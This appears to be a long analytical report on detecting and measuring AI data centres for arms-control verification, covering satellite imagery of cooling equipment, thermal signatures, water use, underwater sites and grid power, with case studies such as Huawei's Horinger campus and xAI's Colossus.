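Epoch AI usually starts with a published source, such as a company announcement, news article, social media post or commercial database. Sometimes the source gives only a rough location. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of Madison County by eye. They noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they discovered Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

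Once they have a location, the researchers go through older images to date the construction. Sentinel-2's images are sharp enough to show when builders cleared the land and when the roofs went on. To study the cooling equipment, they buy sharper images or pay a satellite company to take new ones. From these they identify the type of equipment, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter.

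A statistical model then turns these measurements into megawatts. Epoch AI fitted it to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products, which show how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The conversion takes two steps:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The *cooling overhead* accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. *Peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information. Suppose an analyst counts 50 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, and assumes a cooling overhead of 1.1. Dividing the total of 100 MW by 1.1 gives about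 91 MW for the computing equipment. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.2 shows that the whole site can draw about 109 MW.

Google's campus in Omaha provided a check. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, from which the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts, so

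144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only the towers' capacity. Epoch AI attributes 79 MW of IT power to each Omaha building, well under half of what these towers could cool. Spare capacity, or towers that also serve other buildings, might explain the difference. Either way, an analyst who counted the towers correctly but assumed that one building was using their full capacity would greatly overestimate that building's computing power.

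The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the power, which requires information that photographs don't contain. Epoch AI infers the type of chip from the data centre's owner and opening date, using its records of which companies bought which chips and when. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network.

### The size of the error

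According to manufacturers' specifications, the same cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. The model's results fell between 77% and 118% of other available figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips. But the researchers had adjusted the model using those same figures after finding larger errors, so the comparison is not an independent test. Their estimate that 80% of results lie within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power is a safer guide. For a site with a true IT power of 100 MW, 80% of results would be between 71 and 140 MW.

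Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind could look plausible and go unnoticed.

Other sources narrow the range. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Analysts would have far fewer documents to compare for a secret site. Even a perfect estimate would give the site's capacity rather than its actual power use. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

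### Huawei's campus at Horinger

China publishes less about its data centres than the United States does, so a Chinese site is a harder and more relevant test of the method. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied it to a Huawei campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, so the buildings themselves revealed little, but the cooling equipment on their roofs differed. In the northern zone, one roof had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, while the one next to it had no visible cooling equipment. The roofs in the western and southern zones had many more cooling units.

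Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, and left them out. This partly answers Scher and Thiergart, who thought satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. But Cottier and Bye already knew the buildings were data centres, and Huawei's documents indicated that the campus had servers designed for large AI models.

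In the two remaining zones, four buildings looked complete, and the model estimated their combined IT power capacity at 286 MW. The images also showed signs that some buildings were running. One showed what looked like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had coloured ghost images around them, a sign that they were turning. Many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different position in each colour. Three of the buildings had shown signs of operation by August 2026.

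Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site's construction through dated images. Builders started clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later, in June 2025. In March 2026 a second building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was visible, so the researchers waited to count it as operational. They counted it in May, by which time its fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

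Epoch AI estimates that 170 MW is now in use, rising to 216 MW when the fourth building opens. The 216 MW figure is lower than 286 MW mostly because of a report that about 76% of the racks in the district are occupied, which no satellite could show. Multiplying 286 by 0.76 gives 217.

Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even the top of the range would be only about 13%, so Horinger is far smaller despite the uncertainty. The uncertainty would matter more to a treaty inspector trying to work out how long a training run would take there. The example run of 10^27 FLOP needs 320,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. Horinger would need about a year at the central estimate, but less than seven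 months at the top of the range and more than two years at the bottom.

### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists used images to check public statements about two sites. The first was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had started, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed ground within a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. In an image taken 18 days earlier, much of the eastern part of the site was still bare earth without foundations. The metal framework was only nearing completion in late August.

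The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had originally promised an operating data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April statement it expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026. The later date fits the images better.

Aerial photographs revealed excess gas turbines at Colossus, the older of two data centres that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. In 2024 xAI had the prospect of permits for 15 temporary turbines, but by April 2025 the site had 35. The photographs were taken on a flight arranged for that purpose. After public complaints xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The Federation of American Scientists thinks a satellite could also have caught the original breach, which is plausible because the later count came from a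 satellite image.

Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's method gives a power estimate of about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The substations were more informative. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 MW, and a third substation of roughly the same size later appeared in the images. An analyst could infer that it would also supply about 150 MW, which was consistent with the utility's plans.

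Satellite images are good for checking a specific claim about a known location. Treaty inspectors would need to do the same at declared sites, where they might check whether an owner has added cooling equipment since the last report. Looking for an undeclared site is different because the analyst has no location or claim to check.

### Why a cooling tower stands out and a chiller does not

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that at 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre's cooling equipment looks unusual enough among ordinary buildings to be useful in a search. Computing equipment of that capacity fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Removing the heat requires an array of cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

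In a US government survey of commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A tall array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual.

The cooling equipment at a 1 MW data centre does not look unusual. The standard designs that manufacturers sell for a site of that size use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers, and the same chillers cool hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. Central chillers of all types serve 19% of commercial floor space in the United States. An analyst who flagged every mid-sized building with a chiller would mostly flag offices, shops, hotels and other ordinary buildings.

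Few small commercial buildings have cooling towers, but 3% of a million buildings is still 30,000. The size of the array would rule out most of these, since they have only a modest unit on the roof, but the survey's percentages don't measure size. The survey also leaves out factories, many of which need cooling towers for their own processes. A 10 MW site stands out in this way only if its owner chooses a small building, because the same towers would look normal at a half-empty factory of 20,000 square metres.

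Some data centres have no visible fans even though their owners aren't trying to hide anything. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can house tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover such buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space, but a covert developer could spread the chips out in a larger building. Placing the computers under water would remove the need for chillers and cooling towers, although Teague and colleagues think a cheat would more likely build underground or disguise the site as ordinary industry.

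### One classifier and four misses

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW and may fail below that. They acknowledge that the figure comes from one piece of research, Joshua Clymer's 2025 *classifier*, a program that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data centre. It recognised every site above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

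Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites above 10 MW Clymer tested. Unless the sample was large, a program could find 100% of the test sites and still miss a fair number of others. If there were ten test sites, a program that finds only three quarters of such sites would still find all ten about 6% of the time, because 0.75^10 is about 0.06. With 30 sites, a program that finds 90% would have about a 4% chance of finding them all.

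The failures are equally weak evidence. A program that could find half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so recognition could start to fail anywhere in that range, or the program might recognise some 2 MW sites and miss some 12 MW ones. The 10 MW limit is best treated as a round number consistent with the test. It also matches what engineers say about the size at which cooling towers become worthwhile, which is probably stronger evidence than the test.

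Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, which is needed to judge whether a classifier would help in a search. If a country had 100,000 large industrial buildings and five undeclared data centres, a program that recognised all five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other buildings would give analysts a list of about 1,005 addresses. Fewer than one in 200 would be undeclared data centres. Analysts could check a list that long using sharper images and other evidence, so the program might still be worth running. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, however, the list would have about 10,000 addresses.

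The Federation of American Scientists considers automatic detection of data centres mainly conceptual for now, because a good program would need many training images and would have to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. However, Clymer's test shows that a program can do part of this task on a limited sample.

### Sites that somebody had already announced

Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI estimated that the share had reached 46% by 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. In late November 2026, Epoch AI counted 96 data centres in the catalogue, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% for the share of chips with a known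 location is therefore out of date.

The 46% figure could understate or overstate how well satellites detect AI data centres. Much of the missing 54% is not hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, covers the United States more thoroughly than other countries, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Sites below 100 MW are more likely to escape notice, and together they could hold a great deal of computing. But most of the 96 sites had appeared in the news, in a database or in a company's own announcements before Epoch AI looked at any images. Construction at Horinger, for example, began with an official ceremony. The researchers' achievement was to measure these sites, using cooling equipment as evidence. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that the group concentrates on cooling because it is a useful clue to power consumption.

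The search of Madison County comes closest to a real search for a hidden site. The researchers knew the county and the company but not the address, and they found the buildings by eye. However, they already knew that there was something to find and what Amazon's buildings looked like. The county also covers only about 1,900 square kilometres, while China is roughly 5,000 times as large. In New Albany, the researchers found sites without a tip about them, but they were already looking at a business park that contained a large data centre.

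The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to identifying data centres without a prior tip, because the buildings may be too generic. For example, an image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced its data centre in Ajman, shows two fenced yards at the site with vehicles, building material and some white storage units. At the time, an analyst could have taken this for the start of a housing estate, like the one under construction next door.

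A controlled test like the one the people sniffer failed in Vietnam would have to use data centres that had never been in the news, and count every factory and cold store that analysts flagged by mistake. It would also have to include buildings with no visible fans, like Amazon's, where analysts would need other evidence of the heat inside.

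## Do waste heat and cooling water give a data centre away?

A data centre must release its heat even if its cooling fans are out of sight, as they are in Amazon's standard design. Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat. If the heat left more slowly than the electricity came in, the chips would soon overheat. Chillers move heat outdoors without reducing the total, and the electricity they use becomes heat too. A site that draws 100 MW therefore releases about 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs.

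### 100 MW as sunlight, vapour and river water

Suppose the site covers ten hectares, or 100,000 square metres. Spread evenly over that area, its heat comes to

100,000,000 watts ÷ 100,000 m² = 1,000 watts per square metre

David Sailor, a geographer at Arizona State University quoted in the trade publication Facilities Dive, puts the heat from a good-sized data centre at 2,000 to 6,000 watts per square metre, compared with only 10 to 20 from a city's buildings, cars and industry. A 100 MW site would fall in the data centre range if it occupied between 1.7 and 5 hectares. Sailor likens the heat to midday summer sun, but a data centre's heat continues at night, and the fields next door don't get the same amount.

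If the site evaporates water instead, each kilogram carries away about 2.45 million joules. It then needs

100 million joules per second ÷ 2.45 million joules per kilogram ≈ 41 kilograms per second

or roughly 3,500 cubic metres a day. At 150 litres per person, that would supply the homes of a town of 23,000 people. Real cooling towers take in more than they evaporate, because operators have to drain some water to stop minerals from building up.

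A site beside a river could pump water through and return it 10°C warmer. Warming a cubic metre by one degree takes 4.18 million joules, so the flow would be

100 million ÷ (4.18 million × 10) ≈ 2.4 cubic metres per second

This is nearly 60 times as much water as evaporation takes, but all of it returns to the river. So the owner's choice of cooling system largely determines whether a searcher should look for hot equipment, missing water or a warm outflow.

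### What a thermal camera measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. Thermal sensors on satellites record this radiation and, after a correction for the atmosphere, convert it into a surface temperature, as *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025) explains. They also work at night. For an ideal surface the formula is

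radiated power per square metre = 5.67 × 10^-8 × T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). A roof at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre. If the ten-hectare site had to radiate its extra 1,000 watts per square metre from its own surface, that surface would have to be at about 127°C. No data centre looks like that from orbit, because fans and water carry the heat away. A thermal image shows how warm the surfaces are, which is only loosely related to how much heat is leaving. For example, a fan that moves twice as much air removes the same heat with half the temperature rise.

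Satellite cameras can hardly detect the hot air itself. They use wavelengths at which air is transparent, so that they can see the ground, and a gas that absorbs little at a given wavelength also emits little. Sailor and two colleagues found that the air leaving the cooling equipment at four data centres near Phoenix was 8 to 14°C warmer than the air around it, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). With a rise of 10°C, removing 100 MW of heat takes about 8,300 cubic metres of air every second, but even that much air is almost transparent to the camera. The camera can see the coils, grilles and casings that the air has warmed, as well as transformers, which heat up when current flows through them.

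Satellites with pixels a kilometre wide routinely find wildfires, which may make a data centre sound easy. But a flame at 800 kelvin radiates about 50 times as much as ground at 300 kelvin, while equipment ten degrees warmer than the ground radiates only 14% more. A signal that weak disappears when the pixel is much larger than the equipment, because the sensor averages over everything in the pixel:

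apparent rise ≈ actual rise × hot area ÷ pixel area

Suppose a data centre has 50 chillers that each remove 2 MW of heat. Each chiller has 30 square metres of surface facing the sky, and that surface is ten degrees warmer than its surroundings.

| Pixel size | Pixel area | One chiller | All 50 chillers in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 12 m² | Up to 10°C, in two or three pixels | Up to 10°C, in about 120 pixels |
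| 100 m | 10,000 m² | 0.03°C | 1.5°C in one pixel |
| 500 m | 250,000 m² | 0.001°C | 0.06°C in one pixel |

The middle row is a best case, because if the chillers straddle four of the 100-metre pixels, each pixel warms by only about 0.4°C. Even a 1.5°C rise would be hard to interpret by day, since a new 750-square-metre roof that the sun has made 20°C hotter than grass has the same effect. In the 3.5-metre image, an analyst could see that the warmth comes from rows of equipment.

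### The bitcoin mine at Rockdale

In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, released one of a large bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-metre pixels. SatVu didn't name the owner, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com report, notes that the Riot Platforms mine, which uses 700 MW, is at Rockdale.

The image shows distinct warm areas on rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu interprets the pattern as showing which parts of the site were active. That is reasonable, because a transformer without a load produces little heat. If SatVu is right, one image can show how much of a finished campus is in use. For Huawei's Horinger site, analysts had to estimate this from a report on occupied racks.

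SatVu's sales claims go further than this. The image was about two years old when the company described it as revealing "near-real-time activity". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from HotSat-1, a satellite that went into orbit in June 2023 and stopped working that December, according to the European Space Agency. A thermal camera measures the roof and the equipment on it, and anything about the inside of the building is inference. Yet Thomas Cobti, a SatVu vice president, told Payload that high-resolution thermal images let people see "what is happening underneath the structure". SatVu's announcement includes neither a power estimate nor a record of which units were running, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. Ordinary photographs of Horinger showed that the site was operating because its fans were spinning, but a later company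 statement, reproduced in ADS Group's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2*, calls thermal data the only kind that can settle whether a site is operating.

The picture also shows an easy case, because the mine is enormous and its location was already known. Thermal images cannot show whether a site is mining bitcoin or running AI, because both turn electricity into heat.

SatVu's newer satellite HotSat-2 reached orbit in March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) showed its first images, which were of energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. The satellite had photographed a refinery in Cuba two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. Commercial service began in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatNews also reported that the first images from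 HotSat-3 followed in December.

Nuclear monitoring offers some evidence from outside the company. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment in which analysts compared thermal images with ordinary ones and open sources, and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operational. These analysts, too, knew where to look. Stanford HAI estimates that one person can review about 100 square kilometres of satellite images a day. At that rate, reviewing images of all of China once would take one person 96,000 days.

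### The disputed "data heat island"

Thermal images with coarse pixels are free and cover the whole world, so a data-centre signal in them would help searchers. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) reported one. The study used land surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS sensors for 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid. For thousands of data centres outside dense cities, it compared the temperature after opening with the average for the previous five years. The temperature rose by 2.07°C on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 9.1°C. The study also found a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres from the sites.

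Marinoni and colleagues assume that heat from the computers is responsible, but the sites were too small to warm so much land. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, notes that most were facilities of around 10 to 20 MW that predate the AI boom. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and so has an interest in the industry, but a simple calculation supports the objection. Masley, a blogger who wrote a longer rebuttal, uses the engineering rule that an outdoor surface loses at least 10 watts per square metre for every degree it warms. Keeping all the land within 4.5 kilometres one degree warmer would therefore take at least

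π × (4,500 m)² × 10 watts per m² ≈ 640 MW

That is more than 30 times the output of a 20 MW site, even if none of the heat rose or blew away.

Judge and Masley think the satellites measured the warmth of sunlit buildings. Masley estimates that roofs and car parks are 20 to 35°C warmer than grass on a sunny day. At a difference of 20°C, 25,000 square metres of roof and car park would raise the average temperature of a 500-metre pixel by 2°C, whatever the buildings contained. The Federation of American Scientists notes that data centre owners often choose pale roofs to reflect sunlight. Masley's estimate may therefore be high for data centres, although asphalt car parks would still be hot.

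Waste heat is harder to rule out at the site itself. Spread over a single 500-metre pixel, 15 MW of heat comes to 60 watts per square metre, which could warm the surface by 4 to 6°C if all of it went into the ground. But most of it rises. Masley's generous estimate is that 2 to 5% reaches the ground nearby, which would warm the surface by roughly 0.1 to 0.25°C.

The building explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because the temperature jumped when the data centres opened, long after builders would have cleared the land and poured concrete. Masley suggests that the recorded opening dates may be unreliable, but still finds the jump a mystery. Heat from the computers doesn't explain it well either, since owners usually fill a data centre gradually.

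Marinoni and colleagues did not compare their sites with new warehouses or shopping centres, so they could not show whether data centres differ from other large buildings. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025), which deals with parks and city trees, also warns that surface temperatures alone can't separate the effect of moving air from that of a change in the surface. Until someone makes the comparison with other buildings, construction is the more likely cause of the warming, and a search of free MODIS data for warming spots would probably find new buildings of every kind.

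Measurements from the ground show a smaller, more believable effect. Between June and October 2025, Sailor's team drove cars with fast temperature sensors around the four Phoenix sites, which ranged from 36 to 169 MW. The team used several cars at once to compare upwind and downwind air at the same moment. Downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average and 2.2°C warmer at most. The team could detect the difference up to about 500 metres from the perimeter, not much farther than Schluckebier's magnetic detector could find a submarine. A thermometer on a car could help confirm a suspected site but would be a poor way to search a region.

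Sailor told an interviewer before publication that the results were still anecdotal because so much depends on the wind. Daytime turbulence mixes the heat upwards, but the plume behaves differently in the morning and overnight. Crews using the people sniffer in Vietnam also had to choose the right time of day and weather.

### Warm by day and by night

Looking for a spot whose temperature stays constant while everything around it warms and cools would miss most data centres, even though they run around the clock. An air-cooled chiller can release heat only if it is warmer than the outside air, so its temperature rises and falls with the weather even when its heat output is constant.

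Suppose the air is 35°C in the afternoon and 20°C at night, and the chiller's surfaces stay 10°C warmer than the air, so they cool from 45°C to 30°C. A dark roof nearby might reach 55°C in the sun and fall to 17°C under a clear night sky. The chiller would then be 10°C cooler than the roof in the afternoon and 13°C warmer at night. A test for constant temperature would pick out a pond more readily than this data centre, because water warms and cools slowly.

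The temperature contrast at night is a better sign. Equipment that is still well above air temperature shortly before dawn almost certainly has a source of heat. Checking for this could remove many false alarms from a list of mid-sized buildings with chillers, since offices and shops often turn their cooling down after closing. Hospitals, cold stores, smelters and bitcoin mines would stay on the list.

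Satellites can't yet follow a site through a whole day. The World Meteorological Organization lists HotSat-2 in a sun-synchronous orbit that crosses the equator at noon, so it passes over most places only around midday and midnight. Its camera detects wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres, where reflected sunlight adds to the signal by day, so the midnight pass is probably more useful. SatVu eventually wants enough satellites to offer 20 passes a day. SatVu's Rockdale release does not compare day with night, and Marinoni and colleagues combined their measurements into monthly averages, so neither shows how many other buildings stay as warm as a data centre at night.

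### Missing water, vapour and warm rivers

Evaporative cooling weakens the thermal signal, which is why Sailor suggests it for reducing the heat that reaches neighbours. On a hot, dry afternoon, the air leaving a cooling tower can be cooler than the air around it. But the site must then draw its 3,500 cubic metres of water a day from a utility, a river or wells.

Where water records are public, high use can reveal a large heat source, but little can be inferred about a site's size from low use. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a Wisconsin Public Radio report, based on public records, that Microsoft data centres will use up to 8.4 million gallons a year, or about 32,000 cubic metres. A 100 MW site cooled only by evaporation would use that much in nine days. An analyst who assumed that the Microsoft data centres were cooled this way would calculate an average heat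 output of just 2.5 MW. Air-cooled condensers like those at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would explain the low figure.

Analysts also have to distinguish water flow from water consumption. The flow in the permit for Google's Omaha cooling towers comes to nearly 800,000 cubic metres a day, but most of this water recirculates, and only about 1% evaporates on each pass. Mistaking the flow for consumption would overstate water use by a factor of about a hundred.

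An undeclared site would leave no public record of its water use in a country that keeps such records secret, and its owner could drill wells. The amount of water wouldn't necessarily attract attention either. The site's 3,500 cubic metres would cover 70 hectares to a depth of 5 millimetres, which is about what a farm would use to irrigate that area in dry weather.

Vapour is easier to observe from abroad. Warm, wet air leaving a cooling tower forms a visible cloud when the outside air is too cold to hold the moisture, as seems to have happened at Horinger. The same tower at the same power may show no plume on a hot, dry day, so a missing plume would suggest an idle tower only if it were missing from several winter images. Power stations and chemical plants make similar clouds, so an observer can't identify a building by its plume.

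How much a warm outflow heats a river depends on the river's size. If 2.4 cubic metres a second at 10°C above normal mixes into a river that carries 100 cubic metres a second, the whole river warms by 0.24°C. The water is warmer near the outlet, but a satellite with 100-metre pixels can measure it separately from the banks only if the river is wide. Teague and colleagues cite researchers who used satellite images to follow warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres. But that plant generates about 5,900 MW, and a nuclear plant releases roughly two units of heat for every unit of electricity, so the outflow carried more than 100 times the heat of a 100 MW data centre.

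### Cooling without evaporation

In a closed-loop system, the liquid that takes heat from the chips stays in sealed pipes, so the owner fills the loop once and tops it up occasionally. If the loop then releases its heat through dry coils with fans, the site uses almost no water for cooling, and the full 100 MW goes into the air. But the site still uses thousands of cubic metres of water a day if the loop passes its heat to an evaporative tower outside. An analyst therefore can't tell from the words "closed loop" in a company's announcement whether to expect high water use.

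Liquid cooling can save electricity on fans and chillers, but the chips produce the same heat however they are cooled. The statement in Facilities Dive that liquid cooling releases less heat is therefore wrong about heat from the chips.

Dry cooling also has a drawback for an owner who wants to stay hidden. Air holds much less heat than water, so the site needs large coils and many fans, which ordinary satellites can photograph and thermal ones can see at night. Larger equipment with more airflow has a cooler surface but is easier to spot. Sailor recommends stronger upward fans to disperse the heat above the neighbourhood. These would also make the plume harder to detect from a car, but the metal would still be warm.

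An owner might instead sell the heat. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (2026) proposes using waste heat to capture carbon dioxide from the air, and assumes that 89% of the heat from servers with eight AI chips is recoverable. At that rate, a 100 MW site would release 11 MW on the spot, little more than a 10 MW site that sold none of its heat. A town's heating network could take much of the rest in winter, and that heat would escape from thousands of homes. In summer the town would need very little, so the site would need enough cooling equipment for the whole load.

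### Under the sea off Hainan and Shanghai

Seawater can carry away heat without fans, cooling towers or evaporation. Teague and colleagues identify the Chinese company Highlander as the only operator of commercial underwater data centres. It has sealed steel capsules on the seabed off the island of Hainan, at a depth of about 35 metres. It installed the first commercial capsule in 2023 and another, with about 400 servers, in February 2025. Highlander's Shanghai facility, which isn't completely submerged, began operating in May 2026 and gets most of its electricity directly from an offshore wind farm. It was running at 2.3 MW that month, and its planned capacity is 24 MW.

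Neither site is a test of concealment, because Highlander publicised both. Both are also far too small for a frontier training run, so Teague and colleagues calculated what a cluster of 100,000 H100s would do to the sea. It would draw 150 to 200 MW, which they divide among 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. In a steady current, the water warms by

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity × current speed × width × depth)

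They assume 200 MW, a cluster 100 metres wide, a mixed layer 10 metres deep, and a heat capacity of 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree. For the rise to stay below 0.3°C, about the size of natural variation in the steadier seas, the current has to reach

200 million ÷ (4 million × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

Coastal currents are usually faster than this, so the warm water would be indistinguishable from the background. The actual Shanghai load is much smaller, at 2.3 MW. Even if all of that heat went into a strip of water 20 metres wide and 10 metres deep, moving at the same speed, the water would warm by less than 0.02°C.

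A thermal satellite has the best chance of detecting a data centre's heat in still water, such as a lake or sheltered inlet. For a 150 MW cluster in a lake where wind moves the water at half a centimetre a second, Teague and colleagues calculate that the water warms by 0.68°C if the heat mixes through 35 metres of water, and by about 2.4°C if it stays within a 10-metre layer in summer.

Teague and colleagues doubt that HotSat-2 would help at sea, because its camera lacks the pair of longer wavelengths that other satellites use to correct for water vapour and measure the sea's absolute temperature. That matters less for a search, which needs only the difference between a warm patch and the water beside it. Dilution is the bigger obstacle, since a sharper image can't show heat that the current has spread too thinly to detect.

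Sound carries farther through the water than heat does. The transformers that supply a cluster hum steadily at twice the mains frequency, 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate the total noise at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, and think a sonobuoy could detect it from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so the listener would usually have to place the buoy inside them. The SOSUS arrays wouldn't help, because they rely on deep water and these sites are in shallow water.

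The hum would be harder to identify than to hear, because ships, pumping stations and offshore platforms produce the same tones. A single offshore wind turbine makes about 156 decibels, more than the estimate for the whole cluster, so a data centre beside a wind farm, like the one near Shanghai, would have good acoustic cover. Teague and colleagues suggest confirming a suspicious sound with a small underwater vehicle that maps the seabed by sonar. An alert host would probably notice the vehicle, so they think an agreement would have to permit such surveys explicitly.

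The sea does little to hide construction and repairs. Each capsule is a large pressure vessel that only a limited number of shipyards can build. A cluster on this scale also needs a power cable from shore, and Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay one. Satellites can watch both the yards and the ships. Watching the ships would not reveal a cable laid before an agreement took effect, but the hardware would still break down. At the rate of interruptions per chip in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, 100,000 chips would have an interruption every half hour. Software could work around many of these faults, but swapping parts would require repeated trips by a vessel to the same patch of water.

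## Do power supply and generator exhaust give a data centre away?

A data centre that releases 100 MW of heat has to receive 100 MW of electricity. The owner can buy it from the grid or generate it on the site, and many do both. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene starts on its own gas turbines and adds grid power later. A grid connection needs power lines and a substation, and the utility meters what it sells. A generator avoids the utility but needs a supply of fuel, and it produces exhaust if it burns that fuel.

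### From the power station to the meter

A grid moves electricity over long distances at high voltage and lowers the voltage in stages as the lines branch towards customers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives typical loads at each stage of the American grid. The table compares them with a site that draws 100 MW.

| Stage | Typical load | 100 MW compared with it | Visible to a foreign satellite | Known to the utility |
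|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage line | Tens of MW to over 1,000 MW | From under a tenth to more than the whole | Route and pylons | Current at any moment |
| Local substation | 10 to 100 MW | At least the whole | Transformers and switches | Load on each transformer |
| Feeder (the line to a neighbourhood) | About 6 MW | 16 feeders' worth | Very little | Load where the feeder starts |
| Customer's meter | Varies | The whole | Nothing | Use every hour or 15 minutes |

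A 100 MW site needs a high-voltage connection and a substation, because no neighbourhood feeder can supply that much power. Even a 10 MW site needs more than a typical feeder carries. From satellite images of the lines and any outdoor transformers, an analyst can estimate how much power they could carry, as with the 150 MW substations at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. But the equipment looks the same whether it is fully loaded or idle, and a smelter needs similar equipment.

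Batteries don't add to a site's power supply, because they only return electricity they took in earlier. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* reports that Colossus has 150 MW of them, to carry it through outages and relieve the grid at peak times. An analyst who added these to the 150 MW from the site's first new substation would count twice the site's real supply. Batteries are more useful as a sign of progress. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2, the newer Memphis site, based partly on a battery yard that looked complete and turbines that looked connected. It also relied on Elon Musk's posts, which would not be available for a secret project.

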